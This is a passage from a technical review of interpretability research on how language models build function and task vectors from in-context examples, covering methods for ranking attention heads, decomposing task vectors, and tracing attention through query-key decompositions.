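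Adding the whole sum at one layer also differs from what the model does, since the selected heads write at several layers. Todd and colleagues found that adding each head's average at its own layer worked about as well in GPT-J. The difference is clearer in newer models. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the outputs separately improved average accuracy in all three models tested, by up to 0.156. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026), the same change raised the average in Gemma-2-2B from 0.44 to 0.57. A single injection may therefore give a poor result even when the heads were well chosen.

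### Other ways to rank heads

Patching one head at a time is slow. The GPT-J ranking needs 448 × 25 × 18 patched runs, or about 200,000, and Llama 2 70B has more than eleven times as many heads. The alternatives are cheaper, but they also measure different things:

| Method | What a high score means | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | Restoring the head's output brings back some of the answer's probability | One per head for each corrupted prompt |
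| Relevance | Much of the answer's score traces back to the head's attention to task-defining words | One forward and one backward pass per prompt |
| Deviation from average attention | The head writes something unusual on prompts for this task | One per prompt, after a pass over ordinary text |
| Random knockouts | Removing the head lowers accuracy | 100 to 400 tests of the model on a sample of questions |
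| Recognition and learning scores | The head's output points directly towards the possible answers, or towards the right one | One per prompt |

**Gradients and relevance.** Attribution patching uses a single backward pass through the network to estimate the effect of patching each head. The pass measures how sensitive the answer's score is to a small change in each head's output, and this sensitivity is multiplied by the change that patching would make. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the head's output. *RelP* describes the method as noisy and less reliable in deep, highly nonlinear networks, and replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back layer by layer and divides it among the components that contributed to it.

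Pham and colleagues use a version of relevance propagation designed for transformers. It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant, and where the model multiplies two quantities, such as an attention weight and a value, it gives each of them half the credit. The score of a head is

`ρ_h = Σ_(j∈J) max(R(A_Sj), 0)`

`A_Sj` is the head's attention weight from the last token S to token j, and R is the relevance that reaches that weight from the correct answer. J contains only the words that define the task, such as *country* in "Predict the country of the capital city". Pham and colleagues marked these words by hand. The approach comes from *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025), which distinguishes the heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that parse the instruction from those that copy text out of the prompt.

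The prompts in this comparison contained instructions instead of examples, so the corrupted prompts for the indirect effect replaced the instruction with unrelated but equally probable text. With 20 heads per model, selection by relevance gave vectors that were more accurate than those from the indirect effect in all three models, by up to 0.194. It was also about 500 times faster, processing an average of 1,339 prompts a minute compared with 3 for the indirect effect. Only the heads chosen by relevance gave useful vectors for translation and capitalisation.

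But relevance had that advantage when one set of heads had to serve every task. When Pham and colleagues chose a separate set for each task, the indirect effect did about as well. This suggests that averaging over tasks caused much of the gap, so the most secure advantage of relevance is its speed. The two methods selected mostly different heads, and the ones they shared were all in the middle layers. Several sets of heads can evidently produce the same behaviour, so a working vector doesn't show that only its heads carry the task.

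**Deviation from average attention.** Adler and colleagues do without corrupted prompts altogether. Their task prompts have the form `hot: cold`, with a colon where the earlier examples have an arrow. From ordinary text they estimate what each head writes at a colon on average, using the head's typical attention from one type of token to another. They subtract this baseline `ẑ_h` from the head's average output at the last colon of the task prompts:

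`r_h = mean over task prompts of a_h − ẑ_h`

The heads with the longest `r_h` form the selected set. A head that writes much the same thing at every colon scores close to zero, however large its output is. The difference `r_h` can also replace the raw average output when building the vector, which gives four combinations of heads and vectors. Adler and colleagues tested them on Gemma-2-2B, with ten heads and no examples in the prompt:

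| Task | Heads by indirect effect, raw outputs | Heads by indirect effect, differences | Heads by deviation, raw outputs | Heads by deviation, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
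| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Selection by deviation fails completely on capitals and currencies, so later layers can't always turn a head's unusual output into the right answer. Selection by deviation does better than selection by indirect effect on French, and on the past tense with raw outputs. For heads chosen by indirect effect, subtracting the baseline raises the average across the six tasks from 0.38 to 0.58. The raw outputs probably include much that these heads write at any colon, which seems to interfere with the task.

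In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings share only two or three of their top ten heads. Ranking by indirect effect selects mostly heads in layers 12 to 15, while ranking by deviation selects mostly heads in layers 6 to 9. In GPT-J, the rankings share four to seven heads, and the two sets produced equally accurate vectors on the three tasks tested. Sets of ten random heads scored at most 0.01, so the choice of heads matters in GPT-J, although more than one set works.

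**Random knockouts.** Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, approach the problem from the side of removal. They set a random subset of heads to zero, measure the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and repeat this with other subsets. They then fit the results with a linear model:

`y = β₀ + Φx + ε`

Each entry of y is the accuracy in one test, and β₀ is the baseline accuracy. The matrix Φ has a 1 wherever a test removed a head and a 0 elsewhere, and x contains the unknown effect of removing each head. There are far fewer tests than heads, so many different values of x would fit the results. Bair and colleagues use the Lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients, which sets most of them to zero. Removing the heads with the most negative coefficients lowers accuracy most. The method assumes that few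 heads matter for a task and that their effects roughly add up.

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so removing each one separately takes 1,024 tests, and a greedy search that picks five heads one at a time takes 5,120. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, removing the five heads chosen using 100 random knockouts cut accuracy by 48.4 percentage points. Removing the five chosen by testing each head once cut it by 47.9 points, and removing the five chosen by greedy search cut it by 55.4. In each case, scores on general language benchmarks fell by only one to two and a half points.

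The lists are less stable than those results suggest. With 100 tests, the method found on average a third of the top five heads from the one-by-one ranking, and with 300 it found about half. Two heads account for most of the effect, since removing just those two lowers accuracy by 35 points. The other three heads in the top five have small effects, and their order is largely noise.

Bair and colleagues do not build a function vector, and they say the heads they select are necessary but not sufficient. When they kept those heads but removed most of the others, the model performed badly. Earlier work found that one of the two main mathematics heads tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A knockout can therefore pick out heads that supply a task's inputs rather than carry its rule. The indirect effect would probably miss such heads, because the corrupted prompt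 leaves the query intact and averaging a head's output over many queries would blur the individual numbers.

Some heads appeared on the lists for almost every task, and Bair and colleagues filter out these "universal heads". Removing one of them, in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, lowered mathematics scores by 81 points and general scores by 38, and the model began to repeat itself. Some of this damage may be a side effect of zero ablation.

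### Recognising a task and learning it

An indirect effect combines two ways that examples help a model. If a prompt labels film reviews as *positive* or *negative*, the model has to recognise that the answer should be one of those two words (task recognition) and learn which reviews get which label (task learning). *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head Analysis* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) scores attention heads separately for each.

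The model's last matrix contains one vector w for every token, and the dot product of w with the final stream gives that token's logit. The vectors of the possible labels span a small subspace. The recognition score is the length of the head's output after projection onto that subspace:

`TR(h) = ‖Proj_Y a_h‖`

The learning score measures how far the output favours the correct label y* over each wrong label y′, relative to that length:

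`TL(h) = mean over y′ of a_h · (w_y* − w_y′) / ‖Proj_Y a_h‖`

A head that raises *positive* and *negative* by the same large amount has a high recognition score and a learning score of zero. A head that raises the correct label slightly and lowers the wrong one has a high learning score even though its output is small.

Yang, Cho and Inoue ablated the top 3% of heads of each kind in Llama3-8B and tested the model on seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, most answers were still valid labels, but accuracy fell by about 30%.

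They also altered the examples so that only one of the jobs remained possible. Scrambling the letters of the reviews left nothing to learn from the text, and removing the learning heads then made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1, removing the recognition heads they had identified with the original labels did little harm. This is stronger evidence for the division than the ablations alone, because each set of heads stopped mattering when its job became impossible.

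The best heads for building a task vector depend on the task. For classification without examples, vectors from recognition heads raised accuracy to about the few-shot level, and vectors from learning heads helped less. Yang, Cho and Inoue then asked the model to write short film reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no fixed list of answers. Another language model rated the reviews, and those written with vectors from learning heads scored higher.

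The same division may explain part of the gap in Todd and colleagues' accuracy table. When the prompt's examples have shuffled answers, the function vector has to supply only the mapping, but when there are no examples, it also has to supply the kind of answer.

Both scores count only direct contributions to the logits and miss any effect through later layers. Function vectors seem to depend on such effects, since Todd and colleagues found that the vectors lost nearly all their influence when added late in the network. Yang, Cho and Inoue found that their recognition heads were significantly deeper than their learning heads. But a direct measure tends to favour deep heads whatever their role, so their depth alone is weak evidence of where recognition begins.

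### What changes the list of heads

The heads that patching identifies depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Shuffling hides heads that carry only what it leaves intact, such as the format. It also removes less of the task when the model can still guess the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, Adler and colleagues found that the right answer still had an average probability of 0.35 on shuffled antonym prompts and 0.28 on shuffled currency prompts, but only 0.04 on shuffled translation prompts. A smaller drop in probability leaves less for any head to restore, which makes the ranking noisier. Pham and colleagues instead replaced the instruction with unrelated text. This removes the description of the answer along with the rule, so a head that carries only the information that a French word comes next can score well.

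The list of heads can also stay the same when the prompt changes considerably. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that patching from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones identified the same function-vector heads, and that these barely overlap with the heads that represent a concept the same way in every format.

In GPT-J, a head's average effect over many tasks is a fair summary of its importance. When Adler and colleagues ranked heads separately for antonyms, capitals and the past tense, they recovered seven, eight and seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had chosen by this average. The failures on translation and capitalisation in Pham and colleagues' experiment show that the average is not always a fair summary. A head that matters for only one of 18 tasks must affect that task 18 times as much as a head that helps a little with all 18 to reach the same average. *Which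 Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages over 37 tasks, so such a head would need an effect 37 times as large.

The averaging probably also favours heads that recognise the task over heads that learn the mapping. Yang, Cho and Inoue found that recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while learning heads varied greatly. If this also holds for open-ended tasks, a ranking averaged over many tasks will mostly keep recognition heads and lose many learning heads.

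**The cut-off.** Indirect effects decline gradually after the first few heads, so researchers have to choose the number K of heads to keep. Ten was enough for most tasks in GPT-J, although some continued to improve with more. In models that process images as well as text, *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) reports that accuracy peaked at 6 to 12 heads and then declined as less informative heads added noise. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) uses 100 heads for every Llama model it studies, which is 15% of the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B. Pham and colleagues used 20 heads, or 3%, in the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

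Because the function vector is an unweighted sum, every added head changes its length as well as its direction. A longer vector can be more effective simply because of its length, so a comparison between two values of K should adjust the injection strength for each. It is also easy to compare the selected heads with the same number of random heads, and to repeat the selection on a different sample of prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, Adler and colleagues' deviation ranking kept seven to ten of its ten heads from one sample to another. The score was therefore reproducible, but the same ranking gave almost no correct capitals.

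## Breaking a task vector into examples, features and words

Even when a task vector works on injection, it is a list of a few thousand numbers whose meaning isn't obvious. To find out what the numbers represent, researchers have split the vector into contributions from individual examples, features of a sparse autoencoder, or words in the model's vocabulary.

### Contributions from each example

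Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which hides how any one prompt produces its vector. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Entang Wang and colleagues instead compute a function vector for each prompt and test whether it is a sum of parts, one for each example.

To obtain one part, they mask the model's attention so that the last token can read only one example and the query. In the antonym prompt, the last arrow would first have access only to `hot → cold` and *clean*, which gives a vector `v_1`. It would then have access only to `big → small` and *clean*, which gives `v_2`. If the examples simply add up, the full vector v should be close to a weighted sum:

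`v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n`

A regression over a whole batch of prompts finds the weights that minimise

`Σ_b ‖ Σ_i w_i v_i^(b) − v^(b) ‖² + λ‖w‖²`

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction on prompt b, summed over the batch. The second term penalises large weights. All the prompts share one set of weights, so the second example has the same weight in every prompt, whatever its words are. This makes the test much stricter than fitting each prompt separately.

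A good fit is not guaranteed, even though a head's output is a weighted sum of values. The softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so hiding some examples changes the weights on all the remaining tokens, by amounts that differ from prompt to prompt. Hiding examples can also change the last token's query vector.

On Gemma-2-2B, the reconstructed vector had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real one. The mean R², the share of the variation that the reconstruction accounts for, was at least 0.875. As a control, Wang and colleagues shuffled the one-example vectors between prompts, so that the regression reconstructed each vector from some other prompt's examples. It still often reached a cosine of 0.80 to 0.85 and an R² of 0.70 to 0.80. Much of what the regression recovers is therefore common to all prompts for the task, and only the improvement over this control reflects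 the particular examples. In a second control, they scrambled the coordinates of the one-example vectors and the cosine fell close to zero, so the fit does depend on the vectors' directions.

The reconstruction also recovered most of the full vector's accuracy when injected into prompts without examples, for vectors taken from prompts of three or five examples. A preliminary check with 20 examples suggests that a closer reconstruction is not always more accurate. For capitals in Gemma-2-9B, R² was 0.69 and the reconstruction was 12% more accurate than the original vector. On a past-tense task, R² was higher, at 0.81, but the reconstruction was 18% less accurate.

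### Where the heads read and what they carry

The past-tense task in that check was deliberately ambiguous. An example such as `let → let` fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while `make → made` fits only the first. Wang and colleagues built five such tasks, with roughly two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one, and ran each prompt in two ways. In the intact run, each example could attend to the earlier ones. In the isolated run, they blocked all attention between examples, and between the examples and the query word, but the last token could still attend to everything.

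These are the regression weights for Gemma-2-2B with five examples. In the past-tense prompts, only the second and fourth examples are unambiguous.

| Task | Run | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals | Intact | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous past tense | Isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
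| Ambiguous past tense | Intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When the examples are isolated, the later ones mostly get larger weights. When they can attend to one another, this bias disappears in the capitals prompts. In the past-tense prompts, the weight of the ambiguous fifth example drops from the largest to about zero, and the two unambiguous examples dominate.

The heads' attention changes in the same direction. In past-tense prompts where three of the ten examples were unambiguous, those three received 32% of the attention to examples in the isolated run, barely more than an equal share (30%), and 61% in the intact run.

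Contact between examples could improve the function vector in two ways. It could change the queries and keys, so that the heads read from more informative examples (routing), or it could change the values, so that the heads carry better information from the same places. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by taking the queries and keys at the last token's attention step from one run and the values from the other. `F(QK, V)` is the best injection accuracy of the resulting vector, where each argument is 1 if that part comes from the intact run and 0 if it comes from the isolated run. This gives four combinations, and the total gain from contact is `F(1,1) − F(0,0)`.

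The effect of changing the routing can depend on which values are in place, so they average over both cases:

`φ_QK = ½ [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(0,1)]`

`φ_V = ½ [F(0,1) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(1,0)]`

These are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint gain between contributors. As an invented example, suppose the vector's accuracy is 0.40 with everything from the isolated run, 0.60 with intact routing alone, 0.45 with intact values alone, and 0.70 with both. Routing gets (0.20 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.225, and the values get (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.075. The two shares add up to the whole gain of 0.30.

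The tests covered 180 settings, combining six models, five ambiguous tasks, three prompt lengths and two arrangements of the examples. Routing contributed at least 5 percentage points of accuracy in 146 settings, and the values did so in 56. The values reached that threshold without routing in only three settings. They also helped less consistently, and sometimes made the vector worse. On ordinary tasks, where every example points to the same rule, neither routing nor the values contributed 5 points in 48 of 90 settings. Interaction between examples therefore matters mainly when some of them are uninformative.

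The routing depends on the last token's query vector, which could depend on the examples or on the query word. Wang and colleagues replaced one or the other with unrelated material, recorded the new query vectors, and patched them into the original run. On the ambiguous tasks, replacing the query word mostly reduced the total attention to the examples. Replacing the examples shifted attention from unambiguous examples to ambiguous ones, and on most of these tasks it damaged the function vector more than replacing the query word did.

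This comparison isn't quite fair, because replacing all the examples changes many more tokens than replacing one word. But on the capitalisation task the query word mattered more than the examples, so the number of changed tokens probably doesn't explain everything. In a preliminary follow-up, query vectors often worked about as well as the originals even when they came from prompts whose examples showed the wrong rule, either copying the input or running the mapping backwards. The query vector may therefore represent something less specific than the exact task.

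The additive result fits the conjecture that a task vector acts as one blended example, but it concerns only how the heads form the vector. It doesn't show that later layers treat the sum as an example. Nor does it explain what a one-example vector contains, which could be the rule, the format, the type of answer or some mixture of these. In the intact run, a "one-example" vector is not even purely about one example, since that example has already read the ones before it. (The fit was also good in the isolated run, where this problem doesn't arise.)

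### Features that detect and execute a task

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, looked for interpretable parts within task vectors. They worked mainly on Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers, and made each task vector by averaging the layer 12 activations at the arrow tokens.

Kharlapenko and colleagues passed the vector through a sparse autoencoder for that layer and listed the active features. There were more than ten on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector was noticeably less effective. This is partly because the autoencoder was trained on streams at single positions, so a task vector, which combines many streams, is unlike its training data. They also tried inference-time optimisation, which drops the autoencoder's encoder and searches directly for a small set of features that add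 up to roughly the same vector. With few features, the result again lost much of the vector's effect.

Both attempts aim for a vector that resembles the original. Task-vector cleaning, the method that Kharlapenko and colleagues developed instead, aims for one that has the same effect:

1. Encode the task vector with the autoencoder, and take the feature activations as starting weights θ.
2. Build a new vector by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its weight.
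3. Add this vector to the stream at the arrow in a batch of 24 zero-shot prompts, and measure how much probability the model gives to the right answers.
4. Adjust θ by gradient descent, leaving the model and the autoencoder unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the number of active features has stayed the same for 50 steps.

The quantity to minimise is

`L(θ) = L_NLL(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁`

`L_NLL` is the negative log-probability of the right answers. `‖θ‖₁` is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and penalising it drives many of them to zero. Raising λ leaves fewer features but eventually weakens the vector. On Gemma 1 2B the procedure takes 100 to 200 steps, or about 40 seconds per task.

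Across Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models, cleaning cut the number of active features by 50–80% with little change in the vector's effect. In many cases the cleaned vector worked better than the original. This is useful for steering but a problem for attribution, because the procedure optimises for correct answers and the features it keeps may not be those that made the original vector work. The cleaned vector also omits anything the autoencoder cannot represent.

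The features that remain after cleaning are often easy to interpret. Kharlapenko and colleagues call the most important ones task-execution features. In ordinary text, these are active just before a word that completes the task. The antonym feature, for instance, is active on *and* in "hot and cold", before the opposite appears. In few-shot prompts, 90% of the execution features' total activation falls on the arrows, where the model must answer.

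Task-detection features are active on the answer in each example. In the antonym prompt, a detection feature would be active at *cold* and *small*, and an execution feature at the arrows. About 97% of the detection features' activation falls on the example answers and none on the arrows. Detection features work best at layer 11, which is consistent with their providing input to the execution features at layer 12.

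To test that connection, Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated the strongest detection feature for each task and measured the activation of the execution features. In most tasks, the matching execution feature became much less active. The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning verbs into gerunds. Like an attribution graph, the experiment held the attention patterns fixed, so it leaves out any effect of detection features on which tokens the heads attend to. That effect was the most important one in Wang and colleagues' ambiguous prompts.

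Injecting a single execution feature usually improved performance on one task without affecting unrelated tasks. Translation tasks were an exception, because they shared a generic translation feature and needed a second feature to specify the language. Subtracting features from prompts with 32 examples was much less selective, since removing features with no specific connection to a task also reduced accuracy on it. The injection results are therefore better evidence that a feature can start a task than that the model depends on that feature to perform it.

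The circuits were also large. Kharlapenko and colleagues estimated the effect of every feature at each type of token, such as arrows or example answers, and kept the strongest. They measured a circuit C by its faithfulness:

`faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]`

Here m is the performance measure, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with all the candidate nodes removed. A circuit with 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6, even though the search covered only layers 10 to 17. A few features are enough to induce a task in a zero-shot prompt, but the model evidently uses many more when it processes a few-shot prompt.

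Features also don't explain how the model carries out a task. The antonym feature marks where an opposite should come next, but its activation doesn't show how the model gets from *clean* to *dirty*. The autoencoder also limits what researchers can find. For some tasks in Gemma 1 2B, they found no single detection feature, only several features for particular words.

### Words from the vocabulary

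A simpler idea is that a function vector makes a certain kind of word more likely. A capitals vector might raise the scores of capital cities, and the query would determine which one the model outputs. Todd and colleagues tested this by applying the logit lens, including the model's last normalisation step, to the function vector and listing the most probable tokens.

For many tasks the list contained plausible answers. The capitals vector gave *Moscow*, *Bangkok* and *Paris*, the past-tense vector gave *received*, *changed* and *killed*, and the plurals vector gave *cards*, *stocks* and *helmets*. The antonym vector gave words with a vague sense of opposition, such as *lesser*, *counterpart* and *negate*. The translation vectors gave mostly meaningless fragments.

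To find out whether these words account for the vector's effect, Todd and colleagues built a new vector that decodes to the same words. Let `D(v)` be the probability distribution that vector v decodes to, and let `Q_k` be the function vector's own distribution restricted to its top k tokens. The reconstruction is

`v̂_k = argmin_v CE(Q_k, D(v))`

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. The match was nearly perfect for every task. They then added the reconstructions to GPT-J on prompts without examples, with these accuracies in per cent:

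| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalisation | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Capitals | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plurals | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

With the top 100 tokens, accuracy on antonyms falls to 4.8%, about what GPT-J averages on the six tasks with no vector at all. Promoting the right sort of word is therefore not enough to produce the right answer. Capitals are the main exception, perhaps because a country's name together with a strong preference for cities nearly determines the answer. Accuracy for the two capitals reconstructions varied by 15 to 18 points between runs, so it isn't clear that matching all the tokens does worse there than matching 100.

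A GPT-J function vector has 4,096 numbers, so matching 100 tokens leaves most of it undetermined. Matching all 50,000 or so should in principle fix its direction almost completely. The accuracy still missing in the last column probably comes from small errors in the match and from the vector's length, which the normalisation step discards. The experiment therefore rules out an explanation based on the top words, but the remaining information could still be in the full list of scores. It may lie in directions that hardly affect which words score highest.

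Todd and colleagues also rule out a related explanation, in which the vector is a fixed offset between word representations. Such an offset v would have to satisfy

`big + v = small` and `small + v = big`

Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v would be zero and the two words would have the same representation. The same argument applies to longer cycles, since adding a "next day" offset seven times would have to return the starting day. Yet with a function vector for "next item", GPT-J continued *Sunday* with *Monday* and *z* with *a*. The vector also loses its effect when added at a late layer, which suggests that it does not simply boost certain words, since a direct boost should work at least as well near the output.

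The words the vector promotes depend on the query. When Todd and colleagues added the capitals vector to a prompt about South Africa, the log-probability of *Pret*, the start of *Pretoria*, rose by 4.7, making it about 110 times as likely. The log-probability of *London*, one of the words the vector decodes to, rose by 1.3, making it less than 4 times as likely. With the French vector and the query *wolf*, the model's first choice was still wrong, but the log-probability of *lou*, the start of *loup*, rose by 6.3.

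Since the same vector promotes *Pretoria* for one country and *Damascus* for another, the later layers must combine it with the query to find the answer. Decoding the vector can at best identify the type of answer, and sometimes it fails to do even that. Nadaf found vectors with more than 90% steering accuracy that decoded to incoherent tokens. Decoding also does not show which later components respond to the vector or how they use it.

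## Tracing attention in an unmodified model

Researchers can find out which components use a piece of information by following it as it moves between positions. Only attention heads move information between positions. Their attention weights are easy to display, but they don't explain the output by themselves.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued against treating attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions. They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as text classification and question answering. The weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that led to almost the same prediction, which makes it hard to call either set of weights the reason for that prediction.

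Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input while the rest of the network stayed fixed, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole adversarial models to match the original predictions while attending differently. They then used each model's weights to guide a simpler network that saw the words without their context. This network performed better with the original weights than with the adversarial ones, so the original weights did contain information about which words mattered. On some datasets, though, uniform attention worked about as well as learned attention, so the learned weights could explain little about the model's predictions there.

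The two papers partly disagree about what an explanation is. Providing the only possible explanation is much harder than describing what a particular model did. In a transformer, one must also choose which heads' weights to look at. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes simple averages over heads as unreliable. It uses ablations to learn how much each head's weights should count. Attention weighted this way reliably performs on par with methods that require many ablations per output.

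### Multiplying weights by values

A head's output is a sum of attention weights multiplied by projected values, so a weight on its own is only half of each term. Suppose a head at the last arrow of the antonym prompt reads from three positions, and we want to know how each of them affects the logit difference between *dirty* and *tidy*. The numbers are invented:

| Position | Attention weight | Effect of the projected value | Product |
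|---|---|---|---|
| *hot* | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| *cold* | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| *small* | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.15 |

The head adds 0.41 in total. *Hot* gets most of the attention but adds only 0.06, while *small* counts against the right answer despite its positive weight. Such a mismatch is plausible, since heads that contribute little of use often put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink.

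The third column depends on the chosen output, so the same three positions would get different credit for a later head that reads along another direction. The product also doesn't explain why the head attended to *cold*, which depends on the head's queries and keys.

### Splitting the query–key matrix

Before the softmax, a head's score for reading position j from position i is

`s_ij = x_iᵀ Ω x_j`, where `Ω = W_Q W_Kᵀ`

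Here `x_i` and `x_j` are the residual streams at the two positions, and `W_Q` and `W_K` are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes Ω as a sum of simple pieces, `Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ`. The directions `u_k` are perpendicular to one another, and so are the `v_k`, while the singular values `σ_k` measure the strength of each piece. The score becomes

`s_ij = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)`

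A term can be large only if the stream at i has a component along `u_k` and the stream at j has one along the matching `v_k`. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied this decomposition to GPT-2 small, where the stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64 such terms. They discarded the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, treating it as noise. If the terms were 8, 5, 1, 0.5, −0.7 and −1.2, they would discard the last four, which add up to −0.4. The remaining two add up to 13, compared with a full score of 12.6.

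The test data were 256 prompts for the *John and Mary* task. The rule typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The number of terms fits what is known about each head. Head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11) attends to the previous token and mainly uses one term. Head 8.6, which helps stop the model from repeating *John*, consistently uses about six. Head 3.0 detects repeated tokens and uses a broad range of terms, as expected if it has to compare everything about two words. The scores were also sparse on 256 unrelated text excerpts.

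To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella take the directions that a head uses on one pair of tokens and measure how much each earlier head wrote along them. If head b added `o_b` to the stream at position i, its contribution through that position is

`c_b = Σ_(k kept) √σ_k (u_k · o_b)`

They use `v_k` in the same way for position j. The square root shares the strength of each piece between the two positions. They keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies 70% of the total, then repeat the procedure from each of those heads that puts more than half of its attention on a single token other than the first. The whole trace needs one run of the model per prompt and no corrupted prompts.

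The trace started from three heads known to copy the right name to the end, and its most frequent edges connected 21 heads. These included 11 of the 16 heads in the published circuit that such a trace could have reached. The 16 include the three starting heads, so the agreement is a little weaker than it looks. When Franco and Crovella used the whole residual stream instead of the few selected directions, the trace missed most of the known heads.

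They also removed individual signals from the stream. These interventions were tiny, and the cosine similarity between the stream before and after was generally above 0.999. Nearly all the removals they tested lowered the logit difference between the two names, and strengthening the same signals raised it. In some exceptions, removing signals at the input of head 9.6 reduced its attention as expected but improved the model's performance on the task.

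### Why a few directions are enough

SVD can be applied to any matrix, so it isn't obvious that its directions should correspond to anything a model uses. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, had already found that earlier layers write into small subspaces that later layers read. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, looked for a reason in a toy model whose features they could observe directly. They trained an attention head to attend whenever one feature was present at the query position and another at the key position. After training, the head had one large singular value, and the two singular vectors associated with it matched the two features.

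They also proved that this happens under fairly general conditions. The match is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions. In the toy model, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75 when the features were about as uneven as those in GPT-2.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so the evidence from real models is indirect. In the Pythia-160M heads involved in the *John and Mary* task, only one to four directions are typically needed to account for a head's preference for a token. This sparsity develops during training. It disappears when Franco, Loughridge and Crovella rotate the directions at random but keep the singular values unchanged, so a few large singular values dominating every score cannot explain it. The largest contributions often come from some of the smallest singular values.

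*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes another way to split the query–key space into interpretable low-rank parts, and uses it to find subspaces for semantic categories and for binding.

### From scores to attention weights

The attention a position gets depends on how its score differs from the scores of the other positions. With only two positions, a score of 5 gets a weight of 88% if the other score is 3, but 12% if the other score is 7. A direction that adds 3 to every position's score therefore doesn't change the weights, yet it would look important in the sum above.

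Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore replaced the raw score with a measure of preference. Their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines it as the score of one position minus the average score of the others:

`r_ij = s_ij − (1/(n−1)) Σ_(m≠j) s_im`

Here n is the number of positions the head can read. Unlike Adler and colleagues' deviation score, this measure compares positions within one prompt. It is positive whenever a position gets more than an equal share of attention, and it is linear, so researchers can divide it among directions and earlier components. But it is only a proxy for the softmax, which depends far more on the strongest competing position than on the average one.

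Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, report that this stand-in let spurious components into the circuits. Their newer method, ACC++, treats each combination of an earlier component and a direction as a separate candidate. It estimates how much each one affects the real attention weight, then removes the strongest candidates one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become the edges of the circuit. On the *John and Mary* task this made the graphs much smaller:

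| Model | Components, 2025 method | Components, ACC++ | Edges, 2025 method | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

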